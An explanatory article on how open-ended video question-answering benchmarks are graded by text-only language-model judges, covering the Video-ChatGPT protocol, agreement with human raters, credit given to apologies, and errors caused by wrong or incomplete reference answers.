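# Grading video question answering with a judge that cannot see the video

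## How a judge that reads only text grades answers about videos

In video question answering, a model answers questions about a video, which lets researchers measure how well it understands video. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a short script can check which option the model picked. In open-ended video question answering, the model writes its own answer, which can be anything from one word to a paragraph. The benchmark stores a reference answer that a person or another model wrote beforehand for each question, and a grader decides whether the model's answer is right. Since 2023, that grader has usually been a text-only judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer but never receives the video. A video judge is a multimodal model that receives the video or frames from it.

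The older method, exact string comparison, counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference. This worked tolerably while systems picked their answers from a fixed vocabulary, but it rejects correct answers once systems write sentences. If the reference is "guitar", it marks both "an acoustic guitar" and "He is playing the guitar." wrong. *FocusChat* (2024) reports that one model's accuracy on the dataset MSVD-QA was 54.6% under exact matching and 63.7% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as judge. Some of that nine-point difference comes from correct answers in other words, and some may come from wrong answers that GPT-3.5 accepted, but the two totals aren't enough to tell how much comes from each.

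Strict matching can reject correct answers even when the options are fixed. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, scored the same run on the QBench-Video benchmark with two scripts. The official script gave 17.3% and a more permissive one gave 50.8%, because 562 of the 868 answers were a letter in parentheses and the official script accepts only a bare letter.

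### The Video-ChatGPT protocol

In *Video-ChatGPT*, Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) introduced a video model of that name and the grading method that most later work copied. A walkthrough from their university, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, titled *Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Video-based Conversational Models*, divides the work between two scripts. One runs the model under test on a folder of videos and the questions, and saves its answers. The other sends the saved answers to GPT-3.5 for grading, and its command line has no argument for the videos.

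For each item, GPT-3.5 receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The prompt, reprinted in *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025), instructs it to look for a "meaningful match" between the predicted and correct answers and to count synonyms and paraphrases as valid. GPT-3.5 then outputs a yes or no and a whole number from 0 to 5, with 5 for the closest match. A dataset's accuracy is the share of yes verdicts, and its score is the average of the numbers. The prompt labels the reference "Correct Answer" and gives the judge no way to report that the reference looks wrong.

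Copies of the protocol differ in small ways. The text of the 2023 paper gives the scale as 1 to 5. The prompt in *Video-Text Dataset Construction from Multi-AI Feedback* (2024) requires an integer but gives 4.8 as its example. *Towards Video Thinking Test* counts any score of 3 or more as correct, so two papers that cite the same protocol may calculate accuracy differently.

Maaz and colleagues applied it to four datasets. Video-ChatGPT scored 64.9% on MSVD-QA and 49.3% on MSRVTT-QA, which both ask about short web clips, 51.4% on the part of TGIF-QA that asks about the content of animated GIFs, and 35.2% on ActivityNet-QA, which covers longer videos of human activities. The reference answers are very short. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) argued in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* that a single-word reference is not enough to grade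 a long answer, because it doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is invented.

The same framework has a second part, in which GPT-3.5 rates longer answers on five qualities. One is "correctness of information", which the paper describes as agreement with the video's content. GPT-3.5 also received no video in this part, so it could only measure agreement with the human-written annotations. Maaz and colleagues repeated this part with an open model, Vicuna-1.5, as judge, and the three video models they compared came out in much the same order. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on GPT-3.5's quirks, but it doesn't show whether the missing video matters, because Vicuna-1.5 also worked from text.

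By mid-2024 this was the predominant protocol for video models, according to *Beyond Raw Videos* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which also showed that GPT-3.5 gave high marks to a stock apology. Newer judges have since replaced GPT-3.5 in much of this work, but they still read only text. *SlotNarrative* (2026) uses the 2023 prompt almost word for word.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses a more careful version of text-only grading. It presents ClueProbe, a benchmark of 1,721 questions about 598 short clips, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge. The researchers write, "The judge sees only text." The judge first sorts each response into answer, guess or refusal, then checks whether the content agrees with the reference in its core meaning, at the level of detail the question called for. A more specific answer passes as long as it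 does not contradict the reference. For questions that the video only partly settles, the judge also gets a written note of the visible clue. The judge is far stronger than GPT-3.5 and its instructions are more detailed, but apart from that note it gets the same input as in 2023.

### Four things a judge may be given

Grading from the reference alone is reference matching, and all the judges described so far work this way.

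Some benchmarks also give the judge a caption proxy, a written description that stands in for the video. In *MMOU* (2026), the judge, GPT-5, receives the question, the reference answer, a caption covering picture and sound, and the response. *CineMME* (2026) gives the judge a caption, a reference answer and a model line of reasoning, and labels the caption "the ABSOLUTE GROUND TRUTH" in the prompt.

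A judge can also grade using the video, with or without a reference. *Video-Text Dataset Construction from Multi-AI Feedback* proposes a prompt that includes the frames, question and answer but no reference.

An invented example shows what a judge can do under each arrangement. In a short clip, a woman takes a pan of soup off the stove and pours the soup into a glass jar. She is alone throughout. The question is "What does she pour the soup into?" The annotator carelessly wrote "bowl" as the reference answer. A caption reads "A woman pours soup from a pan into a glass jar." Four models answer the question, and the table lists the information each judge has for grading them.

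| Answer | True of the video? | Reference only | Reference and caption | Video only | Video and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A bowl." | No | Matches, so it passes | Caption contradicts it | Frames contradict it | Frames contradict it, reference supports it |
| "A bowl, and she hands it to a child." | No: no bowl, no child | Matches, so it probably passes | Caption rules out the bowl but does not settle the child | Frames rule out both | Frames rule out both, reference supports the bowl |
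| "A glass jar." | Yes | Contradicts the reference, so it fails | Caption supports it | Frames support it | Frames support it, reference contradicts it |
| "The sink." | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"A bowl" is an echo, an answer that repeats the content of the reference whether or not the video supports it. A model can produce an echo without seeing the reference. Soup usually goes into bowls, so a model can make the same wrong assumption that a hurried annotator made. When a judge with only the reference passes "a bowl", it makes a false acceptance, marking as correct an answer that the video shows to be wrong. When it fails "a glass jar", it makes a false rejection, marking as wrong an answer that the video shows to be correct. Both errors depend on what the video shows, so a judge can follow its prompt exactly and still make them.

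Even if the annotator corrects the reference to "jar", a model might answer "A jar, and she hands it to a child." The reference doesn't mention a child, so a text-only judge needs a rule for details that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. Most prompts are lenient. ClueProbe's rule passes added detail that does not conflict with the reference. The rubric in *Frames2LoRA* (2026) gives 4 out of 5 to a correct main answer with "harmless extra detail", but its judge has only the question, the reference and the response, and whether the detail about the child is harmless depends on the clip. Making the prompt stricter would catch an invented child, but it would also fail "a jar with a metal lid" when the lid is plainly in the video.

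The caption proxy helps only with details that the caption includes. Here the caption happens to mention the jar, and under a rule like *CineMME*'s it overrides the faulty reference. It does not help with the child, because a detail missing from the caption may still be in the video. If the benchmark's builders wrote the references from the same captions, a mistake in a caption will also appear in the reference, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

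A judge that sees the frames has enough evidence to grade all four answers correctly if the sampled frames include the pouring and the judge does not misread them. Adding the reference helps where the frames are hard to read, but it also creates a conflict in the bowl case that the judge has to resolve. The table covers only the evidence available to a judge, and experiments are needed to find out how well real judges use it.

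Zhang, Liu and colleagues had a person label the content of 95 responses that their judge had also graded. The judge and the person agreed on 88. The judge accepted five responses that the person rejected and rejected two that the person accepted. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84. The researchers describe the two kinds of error as nearly cancelling, which is fair for overall accuracy because the judge accepted three more responses than the person did, a difference of about three percentage points. But a comparison between two models is reliable only if the judge's errors affect both similarly, and 95 responses are too few to establish that.

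### Judges without video and answering models without video

Papers on video benchmarks often report "blind" results, where "blind" usually describes the model under test, not the judge. In this no-video baseline, the model gets the question but not the video, to measure how many questions it can answer from common sense or from the wording.

In the ClueProbe experiments, the judge never had the video, while the ten answering models were tested both with and without it. On questions that the video settles, the models' accuracy was between 83.4% and 97.7% with the video and between 23.8% and 42.2% without it. The judge received the same kind of input in both conditions, so the drop is evidence that most of these questions require watching the video. It does not measure how often the judge errs.

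Other benchmarks fare worse on this test. Piercy and colleagues found that models kept roughly half of their accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks when they got no video. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (Chatterjee, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, given no frames, scored 58.2% on StreamingBench's real-time questions, where chance is 25%. A better judge would not make these questions harder to guess, and because they are multiple-choice, grading them doesn't require a judge to compare a free-form answer with a reference.

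Accepting a lucky guess is also not a false acceptance. If a model that never saw the soup clip correctly answers "a glass jar", a judge with the full video should accept the answer too.

### Preference tuning and DPO

Much of the worry about text-only judges concerns comparing a model before and after preference tuning. Developers first train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), which yields the SFT model. In preference tuning, they train it further on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better than the other, so that it produces answers more like the better one. The measured gain is the difference between the two models' scores under a given judge, while the true gain is the difference in how often their answers are correct.

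A common method for the second stage is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple cross-entropy loss on the pairs can do the job directly. For video, Zhang, Gui and colleagues write the loss as

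$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(V,x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,V)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,V)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,V)}\right)\right]$$

Here V is the video, x the question, y_w the answer marked better and y_l the other one. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The field calls this copy the reference model, but it is unrelated to the reference answer. Each fraction measures how many times as probable an answer has become since training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.1 in their work, sets how strongly the loss responds to those changes. At the start both fractions equal 1, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better answer ten times as probable and the other a tenth as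 probable, σ rises to about 0.61 and the loss falls to about 0.49.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra that makes the reward model unnecessary. For any reward, the best policy that stays close to the reference model has a known formula. Rearranged, the formula gives an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of a fraction, plus a term that depends only on the input. The fraction is the answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Both answers in a pair share the same input, so the term that depends on it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

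The loss has no term for whether an answer is true. Training favours whatever the labels favoured, and the labels need not come from people or from anything that has watched the video. Zhang, Gui and colleagues got theirs from a language model that read captions.

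## The case for grading against the reference answer alone

The main argument for a text-only judge is that annotators have already watched the video. When they build a benchmark, they go through each clip, sometimes frame by frame, and write down the answer. If that reference answer is correct and complete, the grader only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing, which language models do well. A video judge would have to work out the answer again, usually from a sample of frames.

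*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way in a benchmark of 1,000 questions about very brief events. In a sample of 300 questions, 88% of the relevant moments lasted a second or less. One question asks how many times player number 8 hit the ball in a volleyball clip, and the reference is "4 times." Counting the hits requires watching the clip closely, but anyone can tell without it that an answer of "2" disagrees with the reference. For the 764 open-ended questions, the judge gets the reference and the model's answer but not the question. It must compare meaning rather than wording, allow harmless extra detail, and fail any answer that misses a key point, changes an important fact or is too vague.

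### Errors that a video judge could introduce

A video judge can misread the video, an error that a text-only judge cannot make. The best of the 34 models that Liu and colleagues tested answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people who watched the clips answered 84.3% of a sample correctly. Missing frames explain only some of the models' failures. Human reviewers found enough evidence for at least 278 of 300 questions in frames sampled at up to eight per second, yet four open models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly. A judge built on a similar model could receive the right frames and still misinterpret them. Its error rate could be much lower than these figures suggest, because checking a proposed answer may be easier than finding one and a video judge can also have the reference.

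Long videos strengthen the argument, because even people struggle to check an answer by watching. *HEICO-FOCUS* (Mayer, Luttner and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30,000 questions about sponges, needles and other objects that surgeons put into a patient's abdomen during 30 bowel operations. Eighteen medical students tracked the objects through more than 300,000 frames, and many of the reference answers come from their records. Two surgical residents and a medical student later answered 300 questions about the videos. On questions about long stretches of an operation, they agreed with the references 57.4% of the time, and the best model did so 50.5% of the time. On questions that required combining events over time, the three people agreed with the references only 35% of the time. A grader who watched the operation once would probably overrule many correct references. However, some of the disagreements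 may come from errors in the references, and the study doesn't separate these from the human answerers' mistakes.

Sometimes the video does not contain the answer. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, built EVID-Bench from 222 videos that editors or AI tools had altered to mislead viewers. They kept a video only if two strong models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5, failed to notice the manipulation from watching alone. The model under test has to search the web for related footage and explain what is false. A judge with only the edited video cannot know, for example, that an editor cut out the event that triggered a clash at a protest. The reference answer records such edits in a list of three to five false points per video. Three language models then decide by majority vote whether the points in the model's explanation match those on the list.

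Text also takes little compute to grade and regrade. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips of rare or dangerous events, with up to five prompts per clip. This produced about 200,000 free-text responses. If the judge looked at 16 frames for each response, as the models did, grading would mean processing about 3.2 million images, and processing them all again whenever someone changed the judge.

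Their text-only judge, DeepSeekV3, graded the same responses from five models five times. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy never exceeded 0.7 percentage points, and the models' ranking was the same every time. However, InternVL3.5 8B averaged 10.8% over the five runs but scored 8.6% in the main results. Variation between runs is far too small to explain that gap, so something else must have differed between the two evaluations.

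### How closely judges agree with people

A cheap and repeatable judge is still useless if it compares texts badly, so benchmark builders compare its verdicts with people's. Liu and colleagues had three annotators grade 764 open-ended answers, all from one model, Gemini-3-Flash. The judge agreed with them on 96.7%, 97.1% and 97.5% of the answers. Most of the answers were wrong, though, and two graders who reject nearly everything will often agree by accident. Kappa corrects for this:

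$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an answer. For the first annotator, p_o is 0.967 and p_e is about 0.749, which gives a kappa of 0.87. The other two annotators had kappas of 0.88 and 0.90.

If the judge graded each answer once, the counts can be worked out from the published percentages. The judge accepted 111 answers, and the three annotators accepted 114, 109 and 106. Replacing the judge with any one of the annotators would have changed the model's score on these questions by less than one percentage point. The judge and the annotators agreed less well about which answers to accept. Each annotator rejected 11 or 12 of the 111 answers that the judge accepted, or about one in ten.

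Liu and colleagues emphasise a different figure, a false positive rate of 1.07% to 2.14%, which they describe as the rate at which the judge accepts incorrect answers. They seem to have swapped the judge and the annotators, because otherwise the judge's total would change from one annotator to the next. Correcting this gives a rate of 1.7% to 1.8%, which is still very low, but it is a share of only the roughly 650 answers that each annotator rejected.

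Mayer and colleagues used a smaller but more carefully chosen sample of 164 open-ended answers. Another model had accepted half of them and rejected the other half, so that easy rejections would not dominate. They then weighted the results to match the original mix of answers. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with a surgical resident on 90.7% of answers (kappa 0.74) and with a researcher in surgical data science on 92.7% (kappa 0.78). The resident and the researcher agreed with each other on 91.8% (kappa 0.78). The judge therefore agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, which is roughly the best one could expect. It was stricter than the resident in 13 of their 15 disagreements, but stricter than the researcher in only 7 of 13.

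The highest agreement comes from the driving study. Manalu and colleagues sampled 100 clips and took responses from five models. Three evaluators graded each response independently and settled disagreements by discussion. DeepSeekV3's kappa against the resulting labels ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, depending on which model wrote the responses, and averaged 0.96.

Part of the difference between 0.96 and the surgical study's 0.78 may come from how the evaluators reached their labels. Suppose a judge and a person grade 100 answers and each accepts half of them. They agree on the 80 clear answers and on 10 of the 20 borderline ones. Agreement is 90%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If the researchers keep only the answers that several people graded unanimously, the borderline ones may all drop out, and kappa would then rise to 1.00 with the same judge.

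Manalu and colleagues kept the disputed responses, so their figure avoids at least part of this problem. Discussion can still raise kappa by removing some of individual graders' slips and quirks. If the judge in the example agreed with the settled label on 15 of the 20 borderline answers, kappa would be 0.90. A kappa measured against consensus labels is therefore not directly comparable with one measured against individual raters.

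### Matching the reference and being true of the video

What these studies can prove depends on what the human graders had in front of them.

| Study | Judge | Answers graded | Human graders | What they graded from | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed language model | 764, from one model | Three annotators | Answer and reference, no video | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Manalu and colleagues | DeepSeekV3 | Responses to 100 clips, from five models | Three evaluators, who discussed disputes | Response and reference | 0.96 on average |
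| Mayer and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 164 | Two raters | Not stated | 0.74 and 0.78 |

In the Moment-Video and driving studies, the human raters did the same task as the judge. High agreement therefore shows that the judge compares texts much as people do, but not that the accepted answers are true of the video, because nobody checked them against it. The surgical raters may have watched the operations, but the paper does not say so.

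An example from Moment-Video shows how an error could go unnoticed. The question asks whether a clip of a bouncing basketball contains anything that violates the real world. According to the reference, the ball loses its bounce after landing and then suddenly bounces back up. Seed-2.0-Pro answered that the markings on the ball change with every bounce, and Gemini-3.1-Pro also described shifting lines on its surface. Both answers fail under the judge's rules because they miss the key point of the reference. An annotator who read only the reference and the answers would fail them too, and a validation study would count that as agreement, although nobody had watched the clip to check whether the markings change.

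A verdict is right about the video if the judge compares the answer with the reference correctly and the reference is correct and complete. If the judge makes comparison errors on a share m of the answers and the reference is faulty for a share r, at most m + r of the verdicts are wrong. The human-agreement studies estimate m but not r. When r is zero, the verdicts are as accurate as the comparisons. But if r is 10%, a judge that makes no comparison errors could still give wrong verdicts on up to a tenth of the answers, even with a kappa of 1.00 in a text-only check.

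Defenders of reference matching can reply that benchmark builders deal with r when they write the references. Liu and colleagues had two annotators check every question and reference against the video. Manalu and colleagues started from drafts by OpenAI's o3, which saw three frames and a label for the type of event. Some drafts were inaccurate or left out key details. A person corrected each draft against all the frames, and three evaluators then had to approve it unanimously. This checking is evidence, separate from the kappa, that the references are true.

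Neither study reports how many faulty references remained. The human score on Moment-Video gives a rough idea, since people who watched the clips disagreed with the references in 15.7% of their responses. The share of faulty references is probably well below that, because the viewers will have missed some of the brief events. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the disagreements came from faulty references.

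### Where the argument holds

The argument works best for questions with one short, factual answer. Liu and colleagues used the open-ended format only where they expected correct answers to have the same content, and turned the other questions into multiple choice. Mayer and colleagues restricted the judge further, using it only for formats where wording can vary and grading numbers, yes-or-no answers, percentages and times with a simple rule. They automatically fail any answer of more than 300 characters, so a model gains nothing by surrounding the right answer with a page of other claims.

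Longer answers are harder to match to a reference, as a case from EVID-Bench shows. An editor had turned an ordinary video about a working day into a story of oppressive overwork. The tested model noticed the re-editing but called the result a polished promotional piece for the company. Its explanation matches the reference in describing repackaged footage but gets the direction of the change backwards. A judge has to decide whether the overlap or the error matters more, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have systematic biases in this kind of matching. The driving study suggests that a judge can handle longer descriptions if the prompt narrows the comparison. Its judge checks whether the response and the reference describe the same dangerous event, with the same cause and timing, and is allowed to ignore small differences in phrasing.

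Grading against the reference alone also requires a strong judge and checked references, because a text-only judge repeats any mistakes and omissions in them. In the driving study, Llama 3.1 70B had an average kappa of 0.85, well below DeepSeekV3's 0.96. A panel of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Command-R reached only 0.54. The panel accepted a response if any member did, so the low figure reflects that lenient rule as well as the weaker models. Still, GPT-3.5 was the judge in the original Video-ChatGPT protocol, and the good results for newer judges do not show that its scores were reliable.

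A weaker judge may also be less reliable on some models' answers than on others'. Llama 3.1's kappa was 0.92 on Gemini-3-Flash's responses and 0.76 on Qwen3-VL 8B's. Some of that difference could be chance, since there were only about 100 responses per model, and kappa also depends on how many responses are correct. But a judge validated on one model's answers, as in Moment-Video, may not agree with people equally well on another's.

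## What a text-only judge wrongly accepts and rejects

When a text-only judge makes a mistake comparing an answer with the reference, the mistake is easier to find than a faulty reference because people can spot it without the video. In June 2024, Xu and colleagues exposed an obvious error of this kind by giving the judge an apology instead of an answer: "Sorry, I can't help with identifying or making assumptions about content in videos."

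### Credit for empty answers

On the Video-ChatGPT benchmark, GPT-3.5 gave this kind of apology 4.4 out of 5 for correctness. LLaMA-VID, an open video model, and OpenAI's GPT-4V had both received the videos but scored lower, at 2.8 and 3.6. Xu and colleagues then repeated the grading with GPT-4 as judge.

| Answers | Judge | Correctness | Detail | Context | Temporal understanding | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
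| Apology | GPT-3.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-VID | GPT-3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4V | GPT-3.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Apology | GPT-4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.12 |
| LLaMA-VID | GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4V | GPT-4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The apology makes no claim about any video, so it should score close to zero, and GPT-4 nearly always scored it that way. The exception was consistency, which measures whether a model answers two versions of a question the same way. GPT-4 gave the apology 2.12 for consistency, possibly because a fixed apology gives both versions the same answer.

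GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when it gave yes-or-no verdicts on EditVid-QA, Xu and colleagues' set of 439 questions about edited clips. It accepted the apology for 38% to 64% of the questions, depending on the type of clip, but accepted only 16% to 36% of LLaMA-VID's answers. GPT-4 never accepted the apology.

The fault also inflated the scores of a real model, GPT-4V, which often apologised instead of answering. When Xu and colleagues filtered out answers containing "sorry" or "apologize", GPT-4V's correctness score with GPT-3.5 as the judge fell from 3.6 to 3.0, and its score for temporal understanding fell from 3.4 to 2.1. LLaMA-VID's scores stayed the same. But a keyword filter could also discard a correct answer, such as "He apologizes" for a clip of one man apologising to another.

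Later benchmarks deal with refusals more directly. *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025) counted as incorrect all 76 questions for which GPT-4o returned nothing because of a content-policy filter. ClueProbe, by Zhang and colleagues, puts refusals in a separate category. One of its prompts instructs models to reply "Cannot be determined from the video" when the evidence is missing, so a refusal is sometimes the right response. If a model gives this reply and then offers an answer anyway, the judge treats the response as a guess.

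Xu and colleagues noticed two other faults in GPT-3.5. It favoured negative answers, such as a claim that an object was not there, and it sometimes marked an answer down for giving more detail than the reference. They give examples of both faults but don't report how often either occurred. GPT-4 tended to score extra detail highly on the basis of background knowledge. Neither judge could check the detail against the video, so switching to GPT-4 may have removed some false rejections but added some false acceptances.

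### How much stronger judges improved the comparison

*MMBench-Video* (Fang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared weaker and stronger judges by having several of them grade the same answers from two models, Video-LLaVA and GPT-4o. The benchmark has 1,998 questions about 609 YouTube clips, and the judge gives each answer a whole number from 0 to 3 for how closely its meaning matches the reference. Two of the researchers also rated the models' answers to 100 of the questions. The "error" columns show how far, on average, each judge was from the average human rating.

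| Judge | Mean score, Video-LLaVA | Mean score, GPT-4o | Error, Video-LLaVA | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 1.80 | 2.11 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

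GPT-3.5 was off by up to a whole grade on a four-grade scale, and it mostly gave 2s and 3s. Replacing its June version with the November one raised Video-LLaVA's average grade by 0.29, although the answers had not changed. GPT-4 Turbo's errors were less than half as large as GPT-3.5's, and Qwen2-72B, an open model, was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo. Every judge was further from the human ratings on Video-LLaVA's answers than on GPT-4o's, which matters when a benchmark compares two models.

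In these results, stronger judges removed most of the inflation and most of the credit for apologies, but this does not establish that the scores match what happens in the videos. The judge is prompted to grade only similarity to the reference, and Fang and colleagues do not say whether the human raters watched the clips.

With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4o averaged only 0.25 without any video, but it scored 1.82 on questions that test for hallucination by asking about things that are not in the clip. With 16 frames, it scored 2.13 on the same questions. If GPT-4o denied that the thing was there, its answers were true, and a judge with the video would have to accept them too. But if it only said that it could not see a video, the judge was giving credit for answers that did not address the question.

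### Credit for resembling the reference

Style can sway even stronger judges. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on text-only tasks in *Curse of Knowledge*. They had a language model rewrite the worse response in each of 1,056 pairs, using features of a reference answer without changing the response's meaning. Six judges then scored the responses with and without that reference.

The reference raised all six judges' accuracy at picking the better response by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on the original pairs, but lowered it by 0.2 to 4.5 points on the altered pairs. Without the reference, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 69.2% on the original pairs to 59.7% on the altered ones, and adding the reference lowered it by only another 1.7 points. Much of the effect therefore came from the rewriting making the worse response look better in general, even to a judge without the reference.

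In a second experiment, which isolated style more cleanly, Li and colleagues rewrote flawed solutions to olympiad mathematics problems in the style of the official solution, including phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be", without changing the quality of the content. GPT-4o-mini then missed errors it had found before in 55% of cases, compared with 8% for unaltered solutions. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 31% and 15%. The references were correct, so checking them more carefully would not have helped. Models trained to reason at length did no better overall and were often more affected, although not in this mathematics test.

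For video, this bias favours a model that writes like whoever wrote the references. It may have affected EditVid-QA, where GPT-4V drafted the questions and answers and human annotators rewrote the wrong answers. The annotators found GPT-4V's drafts extremely accurate for meme videos, so many of those references probably kept its wording. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on the meme questions, it scored 80.6%, and the next best model scored 26.0%. Xu and colleagues credit GPT-4V's background knowledge and ability to read on-screen text, which may well explain most of the gap. The style of the references may also have helped, but the scores don't show how much. The risk is greatest when references are long and come from the tested model or a closely related one, because a one-word reference has no style to imitate.

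### Wrong references

If the reference is wrong, a judge that accurately compares the answer with it will reproduce the mistake. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues tested how readily judges do this. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook physics questions. They marked each answer without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution. To make the false solutions, the researchers had a model corrupt the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or making the answer ten times too large. The researchers compared the models' marks with those given by three people.

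On average, the five models' marks differed from the human marks by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct one, and 31.6% with the false one, so a wrong reference was much worse than none. People had given full marks to 652 of the answers. With the false solution, the models deducted 29% to 60% of the marks for these answers, depending on the model, compared with roughly 4% to 12% in the other two conditions. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to fully correct work.

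The models were instructed to mark strictly against the solution, so some of this deference was in line with their instructions. They also kept much of their ability to rank answers. The correlation between their ranking and the human one fell from 0.885 with correct solutions to 0.772 with false ones. These correlations are for individual answers and don't establish how reliable a comparison between two models would be.

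A physics judge can discover that a reference solution is wrong by redoing the calculation, but a text-only judge of a video question cannot check the reference against the video. In the soup example, a more capable judge would still pass the answer that echoes the reference and fail the correct one.

How much this matters depends on how many references are wrong, and careful checking can make that number small. For *TraceAV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about long videos with sound, three auditors watched every relevant segment for a sample of 330 items and rejected four (1.2%). With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 3%. The builders had already replayed the videos to correct the model-written descriptions behind the questions, so benchmarks with less checking may have more errors.

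*Video-Index* (2026), a collection of video benchmarks, attributes 5% of the 6,863 model failures with an identified cause to faulty labels, including ambiguous answers and mismatched videos. The median share across 30 benchmarks was 0%, so the faults are concentrated in a minority of them. But reviewing failures finds only the faulty references that caused a model to fail. It misses cases where a model's answer matches a wrong reference, because the benchmark counts those answers as correct.

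Checks of the judge can miss these cases for a similar reason. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), annotators who received the model's answer, the reference and the judge's verdict upheld 99% of 300 verdicts. A wrong reference would have misled them as well as the judge. Finding a wrong reference requires looking at the video. *VideoMemBench* (2026) uses a multimodal model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives frames from the part of the video that should contain the evidence. The model is prompted to answer the question before reading the reference and then compare the two. This check is needed only once per question, however many models the benchmark later tests.

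### Incomplete references

A reference can also be true but leave out other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured this on short general-knowledge questions, again without video. They compared judges' verdicts with human verdicts on whether the answers were factually correct. Of 624 answers, a yes-or-no judge that relied on the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections came from incomplete references.

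One test of whether the judge or the reference was at fault used 26 answers that people had found correct but the dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect. A perfect judge would score each one 1. Judges with only the references averaged 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also had facts retrieved from outside sources averaged 0.65 to 0.78, so missing information was a large part of the problem.

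A later sample of 998 answers showed the same imbalance. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. For questions like these, an answer marked correct is therefore much more likely to have been graded accurately than one marked incorrect.

Extra facts also have drawbacks. Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise consults a note based on Wikipedia. On the later sample, it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the yes-or-no judge that had only the references. In one of their earlier sets of answers, the references-only judge also had a lower overall error, 0.046 against 0.069. The researchers conclude that matching is hard to improve on when the references are complete and up to date.

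The ratio of 5 to 66 may not hold for video. False rejections may be just as common, since one clip can support several true answers. For example, a man at a stove may be cooking, talking to the camera and demonstrating a recipe, while the reference mentions only one of these. But false acceptances could be more common than in Feng and colleagues' data, because answers about videos are often longer and mistaken references are harder to notice when checking them means watching a clip.

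Some false rejections come from how the judge reads the reference, not from a gap in the reference. In the physics study, when the models were given the correct solution, the number of answers that all five gave full marks but people gave zero fell from 13 to 2. The number that all five gave zero but people gave full marks rose from 9 to 12. In one such case, the textbook answer was 9.4 yards, and the models gave no credit for 9.361. A written rounding rule could fix that without more evidence, and the same is true for times and distances in a video.

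Text-only judges are better than automatic matching scripts at recognising correct answers in different words. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a text-only judge reviewed answers about images that a matching script had rejected. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, it accepted between 28% and 48% of them, depending on the model that wrote them. On a set of questions about charts, it accepted at most 4%. The judge reviewed only rejected answers, so it could not find wrong answers that the script had accepted, and the procedure could raise a model's score but never lower it.

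### Invented details

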